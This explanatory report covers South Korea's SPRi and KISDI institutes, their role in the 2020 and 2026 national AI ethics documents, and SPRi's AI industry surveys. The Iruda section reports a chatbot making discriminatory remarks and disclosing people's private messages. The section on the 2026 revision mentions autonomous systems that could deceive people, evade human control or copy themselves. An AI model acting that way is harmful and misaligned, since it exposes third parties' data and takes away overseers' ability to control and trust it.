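# SPRi and KISDI: AI policy research for South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT

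## What are SPRi and KISDI, and how are they tied to the ministry?

The Software Policy and Research Institute (SPRi) and the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI) are South Korean public research bodies that study digital policy and do work on artificial intelligence for the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). SPRi concentrates on software and the companies that make it. KISDI is older and covers a wider field, including telecommunications, broadcasting and the internet. MSIT is responsible for South Korea's general AI law, the AI Framework Act (also translated as the "AI Basic Act"), so a study that either institute writes for the ministry may inform regulation.

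SPRi is part of the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), an MSIT agency. KISDI works for the ministry from outside and answers to a research council under the Prime Minister.

### The ministry, its institutes and its AI law

MSIT is a large ministry with a wide remit. Its 2026 budget proposal was a record 23.7 trillion won, including 11.8 trillion for research and development, according to Asia Economy's *Restoration of Abolished "Basic Research" Program to Provide Safety Net for Researchers*. It also has its own AI policy staff. The ministry promoted Eom Yeol to head its AI Policy Office and sent another senior official, Kim Kyung-man, to run the support group of the national AI strategy committee, according to a September 2026 personnel notice in ZDNet Korea (박 (2026), in *[인사] 과학기술정보통신부*). The institutes therefore advise officials who already work on AI full time and decide what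 to do with the advice.

South Korea has used government-sponsored institutes in this way for decades. K-Developedia's *Think Tanks of Korea* traces them to the five-year economic plans that began in the 1960s, when the state needed economic analysis and had few people able to do it. Institutes now carry out studies commissioned by ministries and compile official industry statistics. They also do the groundwork for revising laws and may help draft them. Companies and academics can comment at hearings and forums held by the institutes before officials settle on a policy. In the month it opened, SPRi began a series of ten monthly evening forums on questions such as how to develop a global software company in Korea and how to reform the rules for public IT projects. In the programme it presented at the forum, SPRi (2014) said the aim was to gather experts' opinions and reflect them in national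 software policy.

The AI Framework Act is now the main law to which such work can contribute. A first bill reached the National Assembly in July 2020, and the Assembly later merged 19 bills into the text it passed on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's policy entry *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It aims to develop AI and the AI industry and to give people grounds to trust the technology. The English table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists seventeen articles on technology and industry, including training data, start-ups, data centres and help for small firms. Another ten cover ethics and trustworthiness, including companies' duties of transparency and safety and further duties for "high-impact AI", the Act's category for uses that can seriously affect life, safety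 or basic rights. Companies can face administrative fines for breaching some of these duties. An enforcement decree, which is a government regulation, fills in details that the Act leaves open. The ministry therefore promotes and regulates the same industry under one law, though the number of articles on each side is a poor measure of how much they burden companies.

### SPRi

SPRi opened in March 2014 under a special act on promoting information and communications technology. Its main tasks are software policy research, statistics and analysis of industry information, according to the ZDNet Korea article *SW정책연구소장에 박원재 전 NIA 부원장 취임* (방, 2026). In 2014 SPRi introduced itself as a state policy institute for designing a "software-centred society", a phrase the government also used for its software strategy that year. Its most regular products are surveys of the software and AI industries.

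방 also credits the institute with a large part in three earlier changes: the revision of software law, compulsory software lessons in schools, and the creation of "software-centred universities". SPRi's own publications give some idea of its part in the first. SPRi wrote one issue report explicitly as groundwork for revising the Software Industry Promotion Act. The report argued that the Act defined software and the software industry too narrowly to keep up as software spread into other sectors, and it adopted the view that policy should help small firms and start-ups get started rather than guarantee software companies an income from public contracts. A longer study by 김, *소프트웨어 문화확산 및 가치실현을 위한 법제 개선방안 연구* (2016), went through the Act by subject, from public software projects to regulation and coordination between ministries, and proposed legislative changes for the disputed points. SPRi's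 *SW + 산업∙제도* (2019), which reviewed the institute's first five years of legal research, listed revising this Act and supporting the legislation first.

SPRi clearly did preparatory work on the revision, but these documents do not show which clauses lawmakers took from it. The evidence about the school lessons and the universities is even weaker, because it comes from a news report about a new director, and such articles are likely to summarize an institute's past generously.

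The Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning, as MSIT was then called, funded 김's legal study with a grant from its ICT promotion fund. It also used a fund for broadcasting and communications to support *국내 SW생태계 견실화 저해요인 및 개선방안 연구* (임, 이 and colleagues, 2014), a study of what was holding back the Korean software industry. That report opens with a formal letter submitting it to the minister. Both studies carry a notice that the contents are the researchers' views and may differ from the ministry's official position. This allows researchers to recommend something the ministry has not adopted, and the ministry to pay for a recommendation without being bound to it.

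In 2026 SPRi's fourth director, Kim Hyung-cheol, left to become president of the National Information Society Agency (NIA), another public body, which serves as the AI Policy Center under the Act. Kim took office on 1 April for a term that runs to March 2029, according to Asia Economy's *National IT Industry Promotion Agency Welcomes President Kim Hyungcheol*, and promised to make NIA the "core think tank" for the government's AI transformation. Kim's successor at SPRi, Park Won-jae, came from NIA and took over on 6 July. Park had joined NIA in 1993 and risen to vice-president, and had at times run its policy research and international cooperation.

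Park's first message to the staff, printed in full in 방 (2026), *박원재 SW정책연구소장 "연구 질과 생산성 획기적으로 높일 것*, was unusually frank for such a message. Park told the researchers that outsiders took a cold view of how much their work contributed to policy and industry, and that they should take seriously the complaint that results had stayed in drawers or had not served as a real basis for decisions. Park's proposed remedies included direct channels to government, industry and the National Assembly, and systematic use of AI tools in the institute's own research. A new director has some reason to describe the institute's past work unfavorably, but the head of the institute accepting this criticism should still temper press claims that it has large influence.

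### KISDI

KISDI began on 4 February 1985 as the Telecommunications Policy Research Center. It is based in Jincheon, North Chungcheong Province. Its research topics include competition in telecoms markets, radio spectrum use, broadcasting, postal services and international cooperation, and it also produces statistics on ICT and broadcasting. In AI policy, it is best known for preparing the 2020 and 2026 national ethics documents with MSIT.

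KISDI, unlike SPRi, is on the list of institutes under the National Research Council for Economics, Humanities and Social Sciences (NRC). This arrangement dates from a 1999 reform. Individual ministries had their own research institutes until March of that year, when the government moved 43 of them under the Prime Minister and grouped them into research councils, according to the NRC's 2022 yearbook. The bill for the reform, 기획예산위원회's *정부출연연구기관 등의 설립·운영 및 육성에 관한 법률안*, made each institute a legal person and gave the Prime Minister sole authority to supervise them. Its stated aim was to let researchers devote themselves to research, in return for stricter evaluation of their results and management.

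The NRC's board chooses KISDI's president. The current and 15th president is Lee Sang-kyu, an economist from Chung-Ang University and former senior research fellow at KISDI, who has a three-year term, according to Chung-Ang University's *Professor Sang Kyu Lee Appointed President of KISDI*. Lee succeeded Bae Kyoung-yul, an information scientist who took office in August 2023, according to ITU's *BAE, Kyoung Yul* (2023).

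The NRC institutes receive public money both as direct government funding and as payment for research and other work. Direct funding made up 53.3% of the 2023 budget for the council and its institutes, which was 1,045.3 billion won. Nearly all the rest, 485.9 billion won, was income the institutes expected to earn, chiefly from commissioned research and work for government agencies. These figures cover the whole group of 26 institutes, and KISDI's own split may be different.

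KISDI also does such work for bodies other than MSIT. In January 2020 the Korea Communications Commission, then the regulator for broadcasting and communications, said it would set up an Intelligent Information Society Policy Center inside KISDI. Kim's *A Dedicated Organization for User Protection Policy in the Intelligent Information Age* describes two divisions. The first would forecast the social and ethical effects of technologies such as AI, survey a panel of users about them and study foreign laws on user protection. The second would bring users, companies and experts together to discuss how to apply the principles for a "user-centred" information society that the commission had announced the year before. KISDI was thus working on AI ethics for a regulator in the same year that it prepared the first national ethics document with MSIT.

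### What dependence means for the two institutes

| | SPRi | KISDI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Public institute under the special ICT act, part of NIPA | Government-funded institute and legal person in its own right |
| Chain of supervision | NIPA, then MSIT | NRC, then the Prime Minister |
| Money | Ministry funds, in the two studies described above | Direct government funding and commissions |
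| Subject | Software, its industry and its law; AI | Telecoms, broadcasting, internet, digital society; AI ethics |
| Typical output | Industry surveys, issue reports, studies of legislation | Policy studies, ICT and broadcasting statistics, ethics documents |

On paper, KISDI is better protected from MSIT than SPRi is. The ministry cannot appoint its president or set its budget on its own, and other clients can supply it with work. An early draft of the 1999 reform, 기획예산위원회's *정부출연연구기관 등의 설립운영 및 육성에 관한 법률안*, had a clause guaranteeing the institutes independence and autonomy in research and management. But the same draft had the Prime Minister issue criteria each April for the institutes' budget requests. Vice-ministers also hold seats by law on the 17-member board of the NRC, the council that stands between KISDI and the ministries, and the Prime Minister appoints the outside members. The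 board approves the institutes' management targets and picks their heads.

The board also grades the institutes. For 2021, KISDI and ten other institutes received an A, and the other fifteen received a B. The grades affect the pay of an institute's head and can lead to a request for dismissal. The criteria can change with the government. In 2022, after President Yoon Suk-yeol took office, the NRC renamed its "social value" indicators "social responsibility", cut their weight from 65 points to 45 to reflect the new administration's priorities, and offered institutes five extra points for carrying out that administration's guideline on reforming public bodies. These points are for management more than for the content of research, but an institute's head would still notice them.

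Research topics also follow the government's priorities, at least in part. The council's ten national strategy tasks for 2022 reflected the Yoon administration's list of 120 national tasks, and KISDI led the one on digital transformation. When the council asked for joint research ideas that year, it took up 12 of the 30 proposals (40%) from ministries, the National Assembly and similar bodies, compared with 17 of the 73 (23%) from the institutes and similar organizations. The difference probably reflects both government pressure and public research institutes answering officials' questions, but the figures don't show how much each contributes.

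SPRi is closer to the ministry than KISDI is, because it belongs to one of the ministry's own agencies. People also move between the organizations in this field. Besides the exchange with NIA, SPRi's second director, Kim Myung-joon, has also headed the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory. Lee reports in *Professor Kwon Ho-yeol Appointed as President* that Kwon was running a university software project under MSIT when the NRC board appointed him president of KISDI in 2020. Having a small circle of people who know the ministry well can make advice more practical, but it can also make a blunt report more awkward to write. None of these budgets or appointments is evidence that an official had a finding changed.

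In a message to SPRi's staff, Park promised to protect the independence of research and said its conclusions had to rest on evidence and not give way to pressure. Park also committed the institute to working much more closely with government so that its analysis would turn into policy. The two promises are compatible in principle, but they will conflict the first time SPRi's evidence goes against something MSIT has already decided to do.

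## How did KISDI help write the national AI ethics documents?

KISDI and MSIT jointly ran the expert work and public consultation for both documents, and a KISDI researcher presented the checklist meant to help companies use the 2020 text. It is harder to tell how much of the wording is KISDI's own, because both texts carry the byline "relevant ministries jointly" and the ministry credits expert groups with the drafting.

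### The 2020 Ethics Standards

South Korea already had some principles of this kind. In 2018 MSIT, NIA and the Information Culture Forum issued the "PACT" principles of publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency, according to *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI governance. In 2019 KISDI and the communications regulator jointly announced the regulator's "user-centred" principles. The national AI strategy of December 2019 then gave the government the task of producing a set of ethics standards specifically for AI.

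A research group of AI ethics specialists started work in April 2020. It analysed the main Korean and foreign principles, related them to theory in ethics and philosophy, and produced a draft, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *과기정통부, 사람이 중심이 되는 「인공지능(AI) 윤리기준」 마련* (2020). Experts from universities, companies and civic groups then gave their opinions over three months. If the group started in April and the government adopted the text in December, the consultation cannot have taken the year that Park and colleagues report.

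MSIT and KISDI published the draft on 27 November and planned to present it at a public hearing on 7 December. Citizens could email comments to a KISDI address until 15 December, as Jo reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines*. On 23 December, the ministry and KISDI announced the final version at a plenary meeting of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

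The 2020 Ethics Standards have "humanity" as their highest value, with three principles under it. The first, human dignity, means that AI must not harm people's lives or their mental and physical health. The second, the common good of society, includes access to AI for vulnerable groups. The third, the "purposiveness" of technology, means that AI should remain a tool for human needs and be developed and used ethically.

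Ten requirements put these principles into practice: human rights, privacy, respect for diversity, prevention of harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. Some are broad goals, such as solidarity, which covers relations between social groups, consideration for future generations and international cooperation. Others are close to instructions. Under data management, an organisation should not use data outside its intended purpose, and under transparency it should tell people in advance how a product uses AI and what risks that may bring.

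The drafters described the document as a non-binding moral norm for self-regulation. They did not rank the principles, and left the people affected to work out conflicts between them through discussion. They also wrote in the preface that the document should not hold back research or unfairly burden companies pursuing legitimate profits. Park and colleagues consider the principles and requirements fairly conventional by international standards, but see this explicit concern for industry as the document's distinctive feature.

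Public comment seems to have changed little. The final version kept all three principles and all ten requirements from the November draft under the same names, though the consultation may have changed the text describing them. The Ministry of Science and ICT said in December that it would develop checklists and education programmes, as experts and citizens had suggested. But the minister had promised checklists on 27 November, before the public hearing, so the idea for checklists came either from the earlier expert consultation or from the ministry itself.

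### Making the requirements usable

The self-checklist was meant to turn the principles and requirements into items that planners and managers could check for themselves, since a requirement such as "respect for diversity" gives a product manager little to act on. KISDI's Aram Moon presented it at a seminar on 23 November 2021, eleven months after the 2020 Ethics Standards came out, according to Jo's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability*.

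At the same seminar, the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, presented a companion guidebook of technical requirements for developers and researchers, with methods for verifying them. Separate guidance makes sense because a manager can decide whether to use a set of customer messages, but an engineer has to test whether the resulting system leaks them. KISDI also worked on a framework for teaching AI ethics, which its researcher Seongeun Jo presented with Sunyong Byun of Seoul National University of Education.

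In February 2022, MSIT, KISDI and TTA started an AI ethics policy forum with thirty initial members from industry, law, education, the public sector and other fields. The forum's best-known case was Iruda (also spelled Lee Luda), a chatbot from the start-up Scatter Lab that had caused a scandal a year earlier. At the second meeting, on 8 June, Scatter Lab described its work on a chatbot ethics checklist that it planned to follow voluntarily, as Cha reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*.

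Scatter Lab's chief executive, Jongyun Kim, brought the final draft to the third meeting on 26 August. Two other companies reported on their trials at the meeting, according to Cha's *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*. Alchera had put its wildfire detection system through a technical reliability check, and Lytton Technologies (also spelled Wrtn) had drafted a checklist for its AI writing tool. The ministry planned to publish candidate checklists that other companies could adopt for chatbots, crisis detection and writing.

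These trials are evidence that a few companies found the exercise worth doing, at least with the ministry watching, but they don't show that it made the products safer.

### Checking Iruda against the requirements

Suppose Scatter Lab's planners had gone through the 2020 requirements as a list of questions before they launched the chatbot Iruda. (KISDI's checklist was not yet available when Iruda came out in December 2020, the same month as the Ethics Standards.) Iruda had the persona of a twenty-year-old female student. Scatter Lab trained its language model on real conversations, and the chatbot picked its replies from a database of sentences from women in their twenties. It drew hundreds of thousands of users in less than a month, then heavy criticism for discriminatory remarks and for disclosing personal data. The company suspended the service and later scrapped the model.

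The data management requirement includes the question *"Are we using data only for its intended purpose?"* For Scatter Lab's Iruda, the answer was no. South Korea's privacy authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that the company had collected data such as messaging-app conversations through its other services and used them for Iruda without proper consent. The planners could have found this problem in the company's records without running any tests.

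The answer to *Are we protecting personal information at every stage?* was also no, although answering it took some knowledge of how the system worked. Iruda sent users whole sentences from real dialogues, and the Commission judged that Scatter Lab had not done enough to pseudonymise them. Iruda 2.0, launched in October 2022, composes its replies from individual words, which makes it less likely to repeat somebody's private message, but generative models can also reproduce parts of their training data.

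*Have we minimised bias by gender, age, disability and other characteristics?* The planners might sincerely have answered yes. They would have learned otherwise only by testing the chatbot with hostile and careless users. Scatter Lab later added an abuse-detection model and a penalty system, and reported an average non-toxicity of 99.78% in beta tests, according to Park and colleagues. If that figure counts replies, about 22 in every 10,000 were still toxic. The 2020 Ethics Standards set no threshold for toxicity, so the company had to decide for itself whether that rate was acceptable.

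*Can users control the system when it plainly goes wrong?* A user can stop chatting, but that doesn't help a third person whose details the chatbot has already revealed. The 2020 safety requirement covered control by users but not this case.

A checklist would therefore have easily caught the data problem if the person filling it in had answered honestly and had the authority to delay the launch. In April 2021, the Commission fined Scatter Lab and ordered corrective measures under the data protection law, which applied whether or not the company followed the 2020 Ethics Standards.

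Companies kept working on chatbot ethics after the forum's trials. In September 2023 the Korea Internet Self-governance Organization (KISO), an industry body, published what it called the first chatbot ethics guideline from a private organisation. Naver, Kakao and Scatter Lab were among the companies on KISO's new technology committee, and KISO made the guideline voluntary for its members (KISO, 2023).

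### The 2026 revision

By 2025 generative AI had spread widely and the AI Framework Act had passed. Ministries and agencies had also issued so many separate guidelines that it was unclear how they fitted together. MSIT and KISDI began reviewing Korean and foreign examples in December 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Draft of National AI Ethics Principles Unveiled*. On 13 March 2026 they launched an expert advisory panel. DigitalToday reported that the ministry wanted a draft by mid-April and a final text by June.

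The draft and the final version both came out later than planned. The draft appeared on 28 May, after seven meetings and several written reviews. A nine-member committee discussed the direction and the main issues, and an eight-member working group wrote the draft, according to DigitalToday. The public could comment online from 29 May to 8 July, about six weeks, compared with less than three weeks in 2020. MSIT and KISDI presented a revised draft at a seminar on 14 August. On 24 August they announced the final 2026 Ethics Principles, which a meeting of science and technology ministers had approved. They had collected 153 opinions during the process, according to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles*.

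| | 2020 Ethics Standards | Draft of May 2026 | 2026 Ethics Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic principles or values | Human dignity; common good of society; purposiveness of technology | Human dignity; common good of society; trustworthiness of technology | Human dignity; common good of society; sustainability of humanity |
| Practical requirements or principles | Human rights; privacy; diversity; prevention of harm; public benefit; solidarity; data management; accountability; safety; transparency | Human autonomy; privacy; fairness and inclusiveness; sustainability; safety; transparency | Human-centredness; privacy protection; fairness and inclusiveness; accountability; safety; reliability; transparency |

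Most of the 2020 material remains, under fewer headings. Human rights now come under the value of human dignity, and public benefit under the common good. Diversity has become fairness and inclusiveness. The drafters split up data management, putting limits on the purposes for which personal data is used under privacy and biased data under fairness. Future generations, who came under solidarity in 2020, now come under the sustainability of humanity. The drafters dropped "humanity" as a single highest value. They also dropped the purposiveness of technology but kept part of that idea in the reliability principle, under which AI should stay within its intended purpose and permitted authority.

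The additions mostly reflect how people now use AI. Under human-centredness, designers and users should guard against relying on it too much. Accountability now includes practical remedies for people harmed by AI, and greater responsibility for companies and countries with more AI capability. Reliability involves setting a minimum level of performance for the intended use and monitoring the system while it runs. The 2026 Ethics Principles also define "affected persons", which would include someone whose messages a chatbot disclosed to strangers.

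The documents' treatment of advanced AI has also changed. An appendix to the 2020 text stated that it did not presuppose "strong AI" able to think and act for itself. The 2026 explanatory notes say that more autonomous systems could deceive people, evade human control or copy themselves, but include no test for any of these behaviours. They advise suppliers to prepare ways to prevent, limit and respond to risks to society.

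### What users are supposed to do

Money Today presented responsibility for users as a notable feature of the new principles, although the 2020 text also applied to users and called for a clear division of responsibility between designers, service providers and users. The new principles add more detail. The seven principles consist of twenty statements, and the notes to the 2026 Ethics Principles list separate roles for suppliers, users, and government and society under each one.

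For example, users should check AI output before relying on it, and should not put other people's private conversations or photos into AI tools if doing so would violate their privacy. They should not bypass safety features or make sexual images of people without their consent. When they share AI-generated work, they should disclose the use of AI if the context and likely effect call for it.

"User" also includes any organisation that uses AI in its work. An employer that screens job applicants with a purchased system is therefore a user, and should take care not to put any group at an unfair disadvantage. This seems to me the most important part of the user provisions, because such an employer has far more power over other people than someone asking a chatbot for a recipe.

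### Did the 2026 consultation change the text?

The structure changed far more than in 2020. Between May and August, sustainability moved up from a principle to a value, replacing the trustworthiness of technology. Human autonomy became human-centredness, and accountability and reliability became new principles. These changes were in place by the seminar on 14 August, so they came during or after the public comment period.

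The timing and some of the content are consistent with the consultation having influenced the text. According to Financial News' *AI Ethics Announcement* (2026), civil society groups wanted the government to recognise people affected by AI as holders of rights, and there were calls for clearer procedures for objections and remedies. The final text has a statement on remedies, and its notes advise suppliers to set up procedures for requesting them. But the editorial described these demands as unresolved on the day of the announcement, and the drafting group could have added accountability on its own initiative. Without the 153 opinions and the drafters' replies, nobody can match specific comments to specific changes.

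At the August seminar, Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at the internet company Kakao, criticised the inclusion of training-data disclosure under transparency. Kim argued that legislators had not settled the issue and that putting it in the ethics principles could influence their debate, Money Today reported in *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released*. The final transparency principle does not mention training data, but under the notes, suppliers should provide necessary information, such as the source and manner of use, when they train AI on copyrighted works or other protected material. The notes also include a general warning against reading them as a source of new duties. Kakao's objection may have softened the disclosure provision.

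### The dispute over binding force

The government issued the 2026 Ethics Principles under Article 27 of the AI Framework Act, which gives them a legal basis that the 2020 text lacked. They are still voluntary, and companies' enforceable duties come from other parts of the Act. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI, data and policy at Gachon University, pointed out that there are no sanctions for ignoring them. Choi regards them as a declaration of what the government considers important, and thinks industries and companies need to write more concrete rules for their own services. In *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, an industry official told The Korea Times that the principles cover things AI developers obviously had to do anyway.

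MSIT argues that a common reference is useful even without penalties, because ministries and industries can base their own guidelines on it, which should reduce confusion between overlapping documents. Choi Woo-seok, the ministry official responsible for AI safety and trust support, went further at the August seminar and argued that no additional regulation would be needed if people followed the principles properly.

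The argument for a common reference is reasonable and doesn't depend on sanctions. Choi Woo-seok's stronger claim is harder to accept, because it would require knowing whether companies comply, and the principles include no way to measure that. The Iruda case is also an awkward precedent, because a privacy regulator with legal powers imposed the penalties and corrective measures on Scatter Lab.

The principles are non-binding, but Kakao was concerned that they could shape later law, and at the same seminar the legislator Lee Ju-hee promised to support them through legislation. Financial News expected them to serve as the top-level reference for future standards and sector-specific policies.

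The complaint about vague standards may be easier to fix. MSIT plans guides based on real cases, teaching materials and self-checklists for particular sectors. If the general checklist takes as long as it did after the 2020 Ethics Standards, companies won't have it until about July 2027.

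## What do SPRi's surveys and industry reports measure and find?

SPRi runs two surveys that cover AI companies. The AI industry survey goes only to companies that supply AI. The software industry survey is wider and treats AI as one of six newer lines of business, along with cloud computing and big data. The government can learn a fair amount from these surveys about who sells AI in South Korea, but much less about what happens in the companies that buy it, which is the subject of much of SPRi's recent advice.

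### The AI industry survey

SPRi carries out the AI industry survey, which is an official national statistic (number 127016). The 2023 edition carries the names of both MSIT and SPRi. *인공지능 산업 분류체계 개선 연구* (장, 안, 강 and colleagues, 2026), an MSIT-funded SPRi study of how to reclassify the industry, describes the survey's design. The latest edition the study cites is the 2024 survey, published in 2025.

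The questionnaire has seven parts: company profile, technology and business, sales, staff, exports, investment and development, and obstacles. It is for companies that have AI technology or build it into their products and services, such as a start-up that sells a translation app. The survey excludes companies that only use these products, such as a law firm that translates its contracts with the app.

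SPRi works from a list of about 2,500 to 2,800 companies, which experts advising the institute considered too short. Its categories, which date from 2018, are also outdated. They divide the industry into software, services and hardware, and only software is divided further. Chatbots, image recognition and automation tools all fall under "application software", and generative AI has no category of its own. 장 and colleagues think this makes the results harder to interpret and encourages companies to misclassify themselves. South Korea's standard industry codes don't help, because they were not designed to identify AI. For example, the codes linked to AI hardware in the 2018 scheme include makers of light-emitting diodes.

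The proposed replacement keeps the three main groups but divides them into 13 subcategories, such as AI platforms, hosting, chips and servers. SPRi developed it in 2025 with seven outside experts, who agreed that a company's category should depend on what it sells. A separate question would cover the company's technology, since technology changes too quickly to be a stable basis for classification. SPRi could then count, for example, how many platform companies have their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on.

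The experts had most trouble separating platforms from applications. They decided to classify by function. A platform gives developers tools or access to a model, and an application gives the end user a finished service. Some companies sell both a chatbot and access to the model behind it, so respondents will be able to name a main and a secondary business. The experts had first considered classifying by a company's source of income, with licences and commissions indicating a platform, and subscriptions and sales an application.

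The study also adopts the AI Framework Act's definition of the AI industry, but the survey will cover only companies that develop AI and software companies that build products on somebody else's AI. A carmaker that installs a purchased voice assistant could be an AI business under the Act but would be outside the survey. SPRi will also leave out distributors, which the legal definition includes, because counting both the developer's and the reseller's sale of the same program would inflate the total.

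These changes should make the survey more informative but harder to compare with earlier years. SPRi plans to find missing companies through MSIT's AI voucher programme, NIA's AI Hub, an industry association and databases of start-ups. The survey's count of AI companies could then jump even if there were no new companies. Companies that have taken part in government programmes will also be easier to find than those that haven't.

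### The software industry survey

MSIT and SPRi published the 2025 software industry survey in 2026. It groups AI, cloud, big data, the internet of things, virtual and augmented reality, and blockchain as "new software". The figures for the three largest fields come from 최 (2026), *'클라우드에서 AI로' SW 생태계 중심축 이동*.

| | Cloud | AI | Big data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the field, 2024 | 2,842 | 1,560 | 1,659 |
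| Companies in the field, 2025 | 2,723 | 1,738 | 1,842 |
| Change | −4.2% | +11.4% | +11.0% |
| Share of new-software staff, 2025 | 37.2% | 21.8% | 16.6% |

최 presents this as AI replacing cloud as the industry's main source of growth. That is a fair description of growth, but cloud is still much larger, and big data gained slightly more companies than AI did (183 against 178). The staff figures are stronger evidence for 최's claim. AI staff rose from 10,900 to 12,300, while the total new-software workforce shrank from 60,000 to 56,300 and big data lost staff. AI staff still made up only about 2% of the 643,000 people working for software companies.

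Much of the increase may come from moving people between jobs. The share of companies that said they would fill new-technology roles by redeploying existing staff rose from 87.5% to 90.7%, and the share hiring new people fell from 40.2% to 24.0%. If a company moves a cloud engineer to an AI project, the number of AI workers in the survey rises even though total employment doesn't.

최 also takes the share of AI companies with sales, 80.1% compared with 82.5% for cloud, as proof that AI has become a dependable source of income. The figure can't support that conclusion, because a company with one small paying customer counts the same as one with thousands, and a company with large sales can still lose money on each sale.

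### How many AI companies are there?

The number of Korean AI companies depends heavily on the definition. The strictest count available from the software survey is about 1,390, which includes only companies that already have sales. They make up 80.1% of the survey's 1,738 companies in the AI business. The list for the AI industry survey, which also includes hardware makers, is up to twice as long as the strictest count.

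Counting companies that merely use AI gives a far larger number. In 2025, the Innobiz Association, which represents smaller companies certified as innovative, invited 23,206 of them to take an online survey. Of the 540 that replied, 67.2% used AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *6 Out of 10 Innobiz Companies "Utilize AI"* (2025).

| Definition of an AI company | Number |
|---|---|
| Software company in the AI business, with sales | about 1,390 |
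| Software company in the AI business, with or without sales | 1,738 |
| Company on the AI industry survey's list | about 2,500–2,800 |
| Innobiz company that uses AI | about 15,600, if the respondents were typical |

The last number is the least reliable, because only 2.3% of the companies replied and those already using AI were probably more inclined to answer. The replies show only about 363 companies using AI.

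Monetary estimates differ even more. SPRi has quoted a 2023 forecast by the market research firm IDC that South Korea's AI market would be worth 3.44 trillion won in 2025. Hwang reports that another research firm, KRG, found that 80 listed "AI-related" companies had total revenue of 382.8 trillion won that year, more than 110 times as much. The two figures can't sensibly be used to check each other, because IDC was forecasting the size of a domestic market, while KRG included chipmakers, which export much of their output and also sell chips for products that have little to do with AI.

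### What the companies' answers leave out

A survey of suppliers can't show whether their customers used the products they bought or became more productive. 장 and colleagues point to other official surveys for part of this information, including one in which NIA asks businesses in general whether and where they use AI. But the NIA survey's definitions differ from those of the AI industry survey, which makes it hard to connect growth in supply with growth in use.

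Staff figures have a similar gap. In a 2026 study of the AI workforce, SPRi criticised existing surveys for building their categories around developers. Companies may be short of people who test AI systems, keep them running or adapt them to a hospital or factory, but the surveys record all these shortages as a "developer shortage". SPRi proposed classifying workers by their role at each stage, from planning and data to testing and everyday use. This correction seems useful because training more model developers won't relieve a shortage of testers.

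### Why companies stall after a pilot

In its study of AI industry trends in 2025, which the press covered in September 2026, SPRi argues that many organisations try AI successfully on a small scale and then fail to make it part of regular work. It calls this the "pilot wall" and lists the causes as poor data, weak governance, old computer systems that don't connect with new ones, and staff who lack skills or are unwilling to change.

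The study's main figures come from McKinsey, a consultancy, which found that 88% of companies worldwide use AI in at least one task but only 23% apply it across the organisation and its performance measures, according to 강 (2026), *SPRi “AI 정책, GPU·모델 확보만으론 부족…'파일럿의 벽' 해소해야”*. In South Korea, SPRi says, there have been many trials in government, manufacturing, finance, medicine and education, but quite a few have not moved beyond the trial stage. It blames missing technical standards and performance measures, scattered data and unclear legal responsibility.

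The gap between 88% and 23% doesn't establish this diagnosis, though it is plausible. Some of those companies may have started recently and still be expanding. Others may have found one task where AI is worthwhile and sensibly stopped there. To measure any barrier to expansion, SPRi would need to follow a group of Korean pilots for a few years and record how many expanded, how many ended and why.

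SPRi wants the government to do more than buy graphics processors (the chips that run most AI) and build models. It recommends choosing valuable uses of AI in each industry and helping companies redesign their work around those uses, supported by shared computing and data. These proposals fit the diagnosis well, because a factory with unusable records won't benefit much from a larger national chip supply.

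Another part of the advice fits less well. SPRi also wants "physical AI", AI that operates robots, vehicles and other machines, to become an explicit national priority, as 한 (2026) reports in *AI 모델 다음은 산업현장…韓, 피지컬 AI·에이전트 육성해야*. The plan covers humanoid robots, self-driving vehicles and smart factories, with joint research across ministries, support for parts suppliers, and more sites for testing under relaxed rules. South Korea's strength in manufacturing is a reasonable argument for this. But the plan is a bet on a technology, and could easily produce another round of pilots unless the government also deals with the data and organisational problems that SPRi describes. The study also makes recommendations on safety and risk-based regulation, which relate to SPRi's work on AI law.

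SPRi found that global venture investment figures can also give a misleading picture of South Korea. AI companies' share of venture investment worldwide rose from 23.5% in 2021 to 75.9% by early 2026, mostly because of very large deals. AI's share rose in South Korea too, but the amount invested in AI barely grew while investment in the rest of the market shrank. SPRi recommended more funding for growing companies while keeping the market open to new ones.

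### Did AI cause the fall in graduate employment?

The employment rate of software graduates from four-year Korean universities fell from 68.1% in 2022 to 57.3% in 2024. In a 2026 study of entry-level software jobs, SPRi cites this drop and links the weaker market for beginners to generative AI and, more recently, to AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision. It also notes that software employers now hire more experienced people than newcomers.

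A fall of 10.8 percentage points in two years is large, and the timing suggests that AI may have contributed, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Agents are a much less likely cause, because SPRi describes 2026 in another report as the year when they began to spread through industry in earnest, which is too late to explain what happened to the graduates of 2024.

A rival explanation is that 2022 may have been an unusually good year to graduate, because software companies hired heavily during the Covid-19 pandemic and then cut back. SPRi says any reading of the figures has to allow for this correction. A comparison with graduates in other subjects over the same two years would help, because a general slump in hiring should have hurt them too.

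A rise in the number of graduates can also lower the employment rate. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 people graduate in software one year and 681 find work, the rate is 68.1%. If 1,188 graduate two years later and the same 681 jobs are available, it is 57.3%. An increase of about 19% in graduates could therefore explain the whole fall with no loss of jobs, so the rate alone isn't enough to identify AI as the cause.

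SPRi concludes that the recent decline is not a general fall in demand for software workers. In its data, the number of entry-level software jobs grew faster than total employment in South Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom between 2018 and 2025. Official forecasts put the growth of the software workforce over the next ten years at 13.2% in South Korea, 14.8% in the US and 7.1% in the UK, also faster than the overall workforce in each country.

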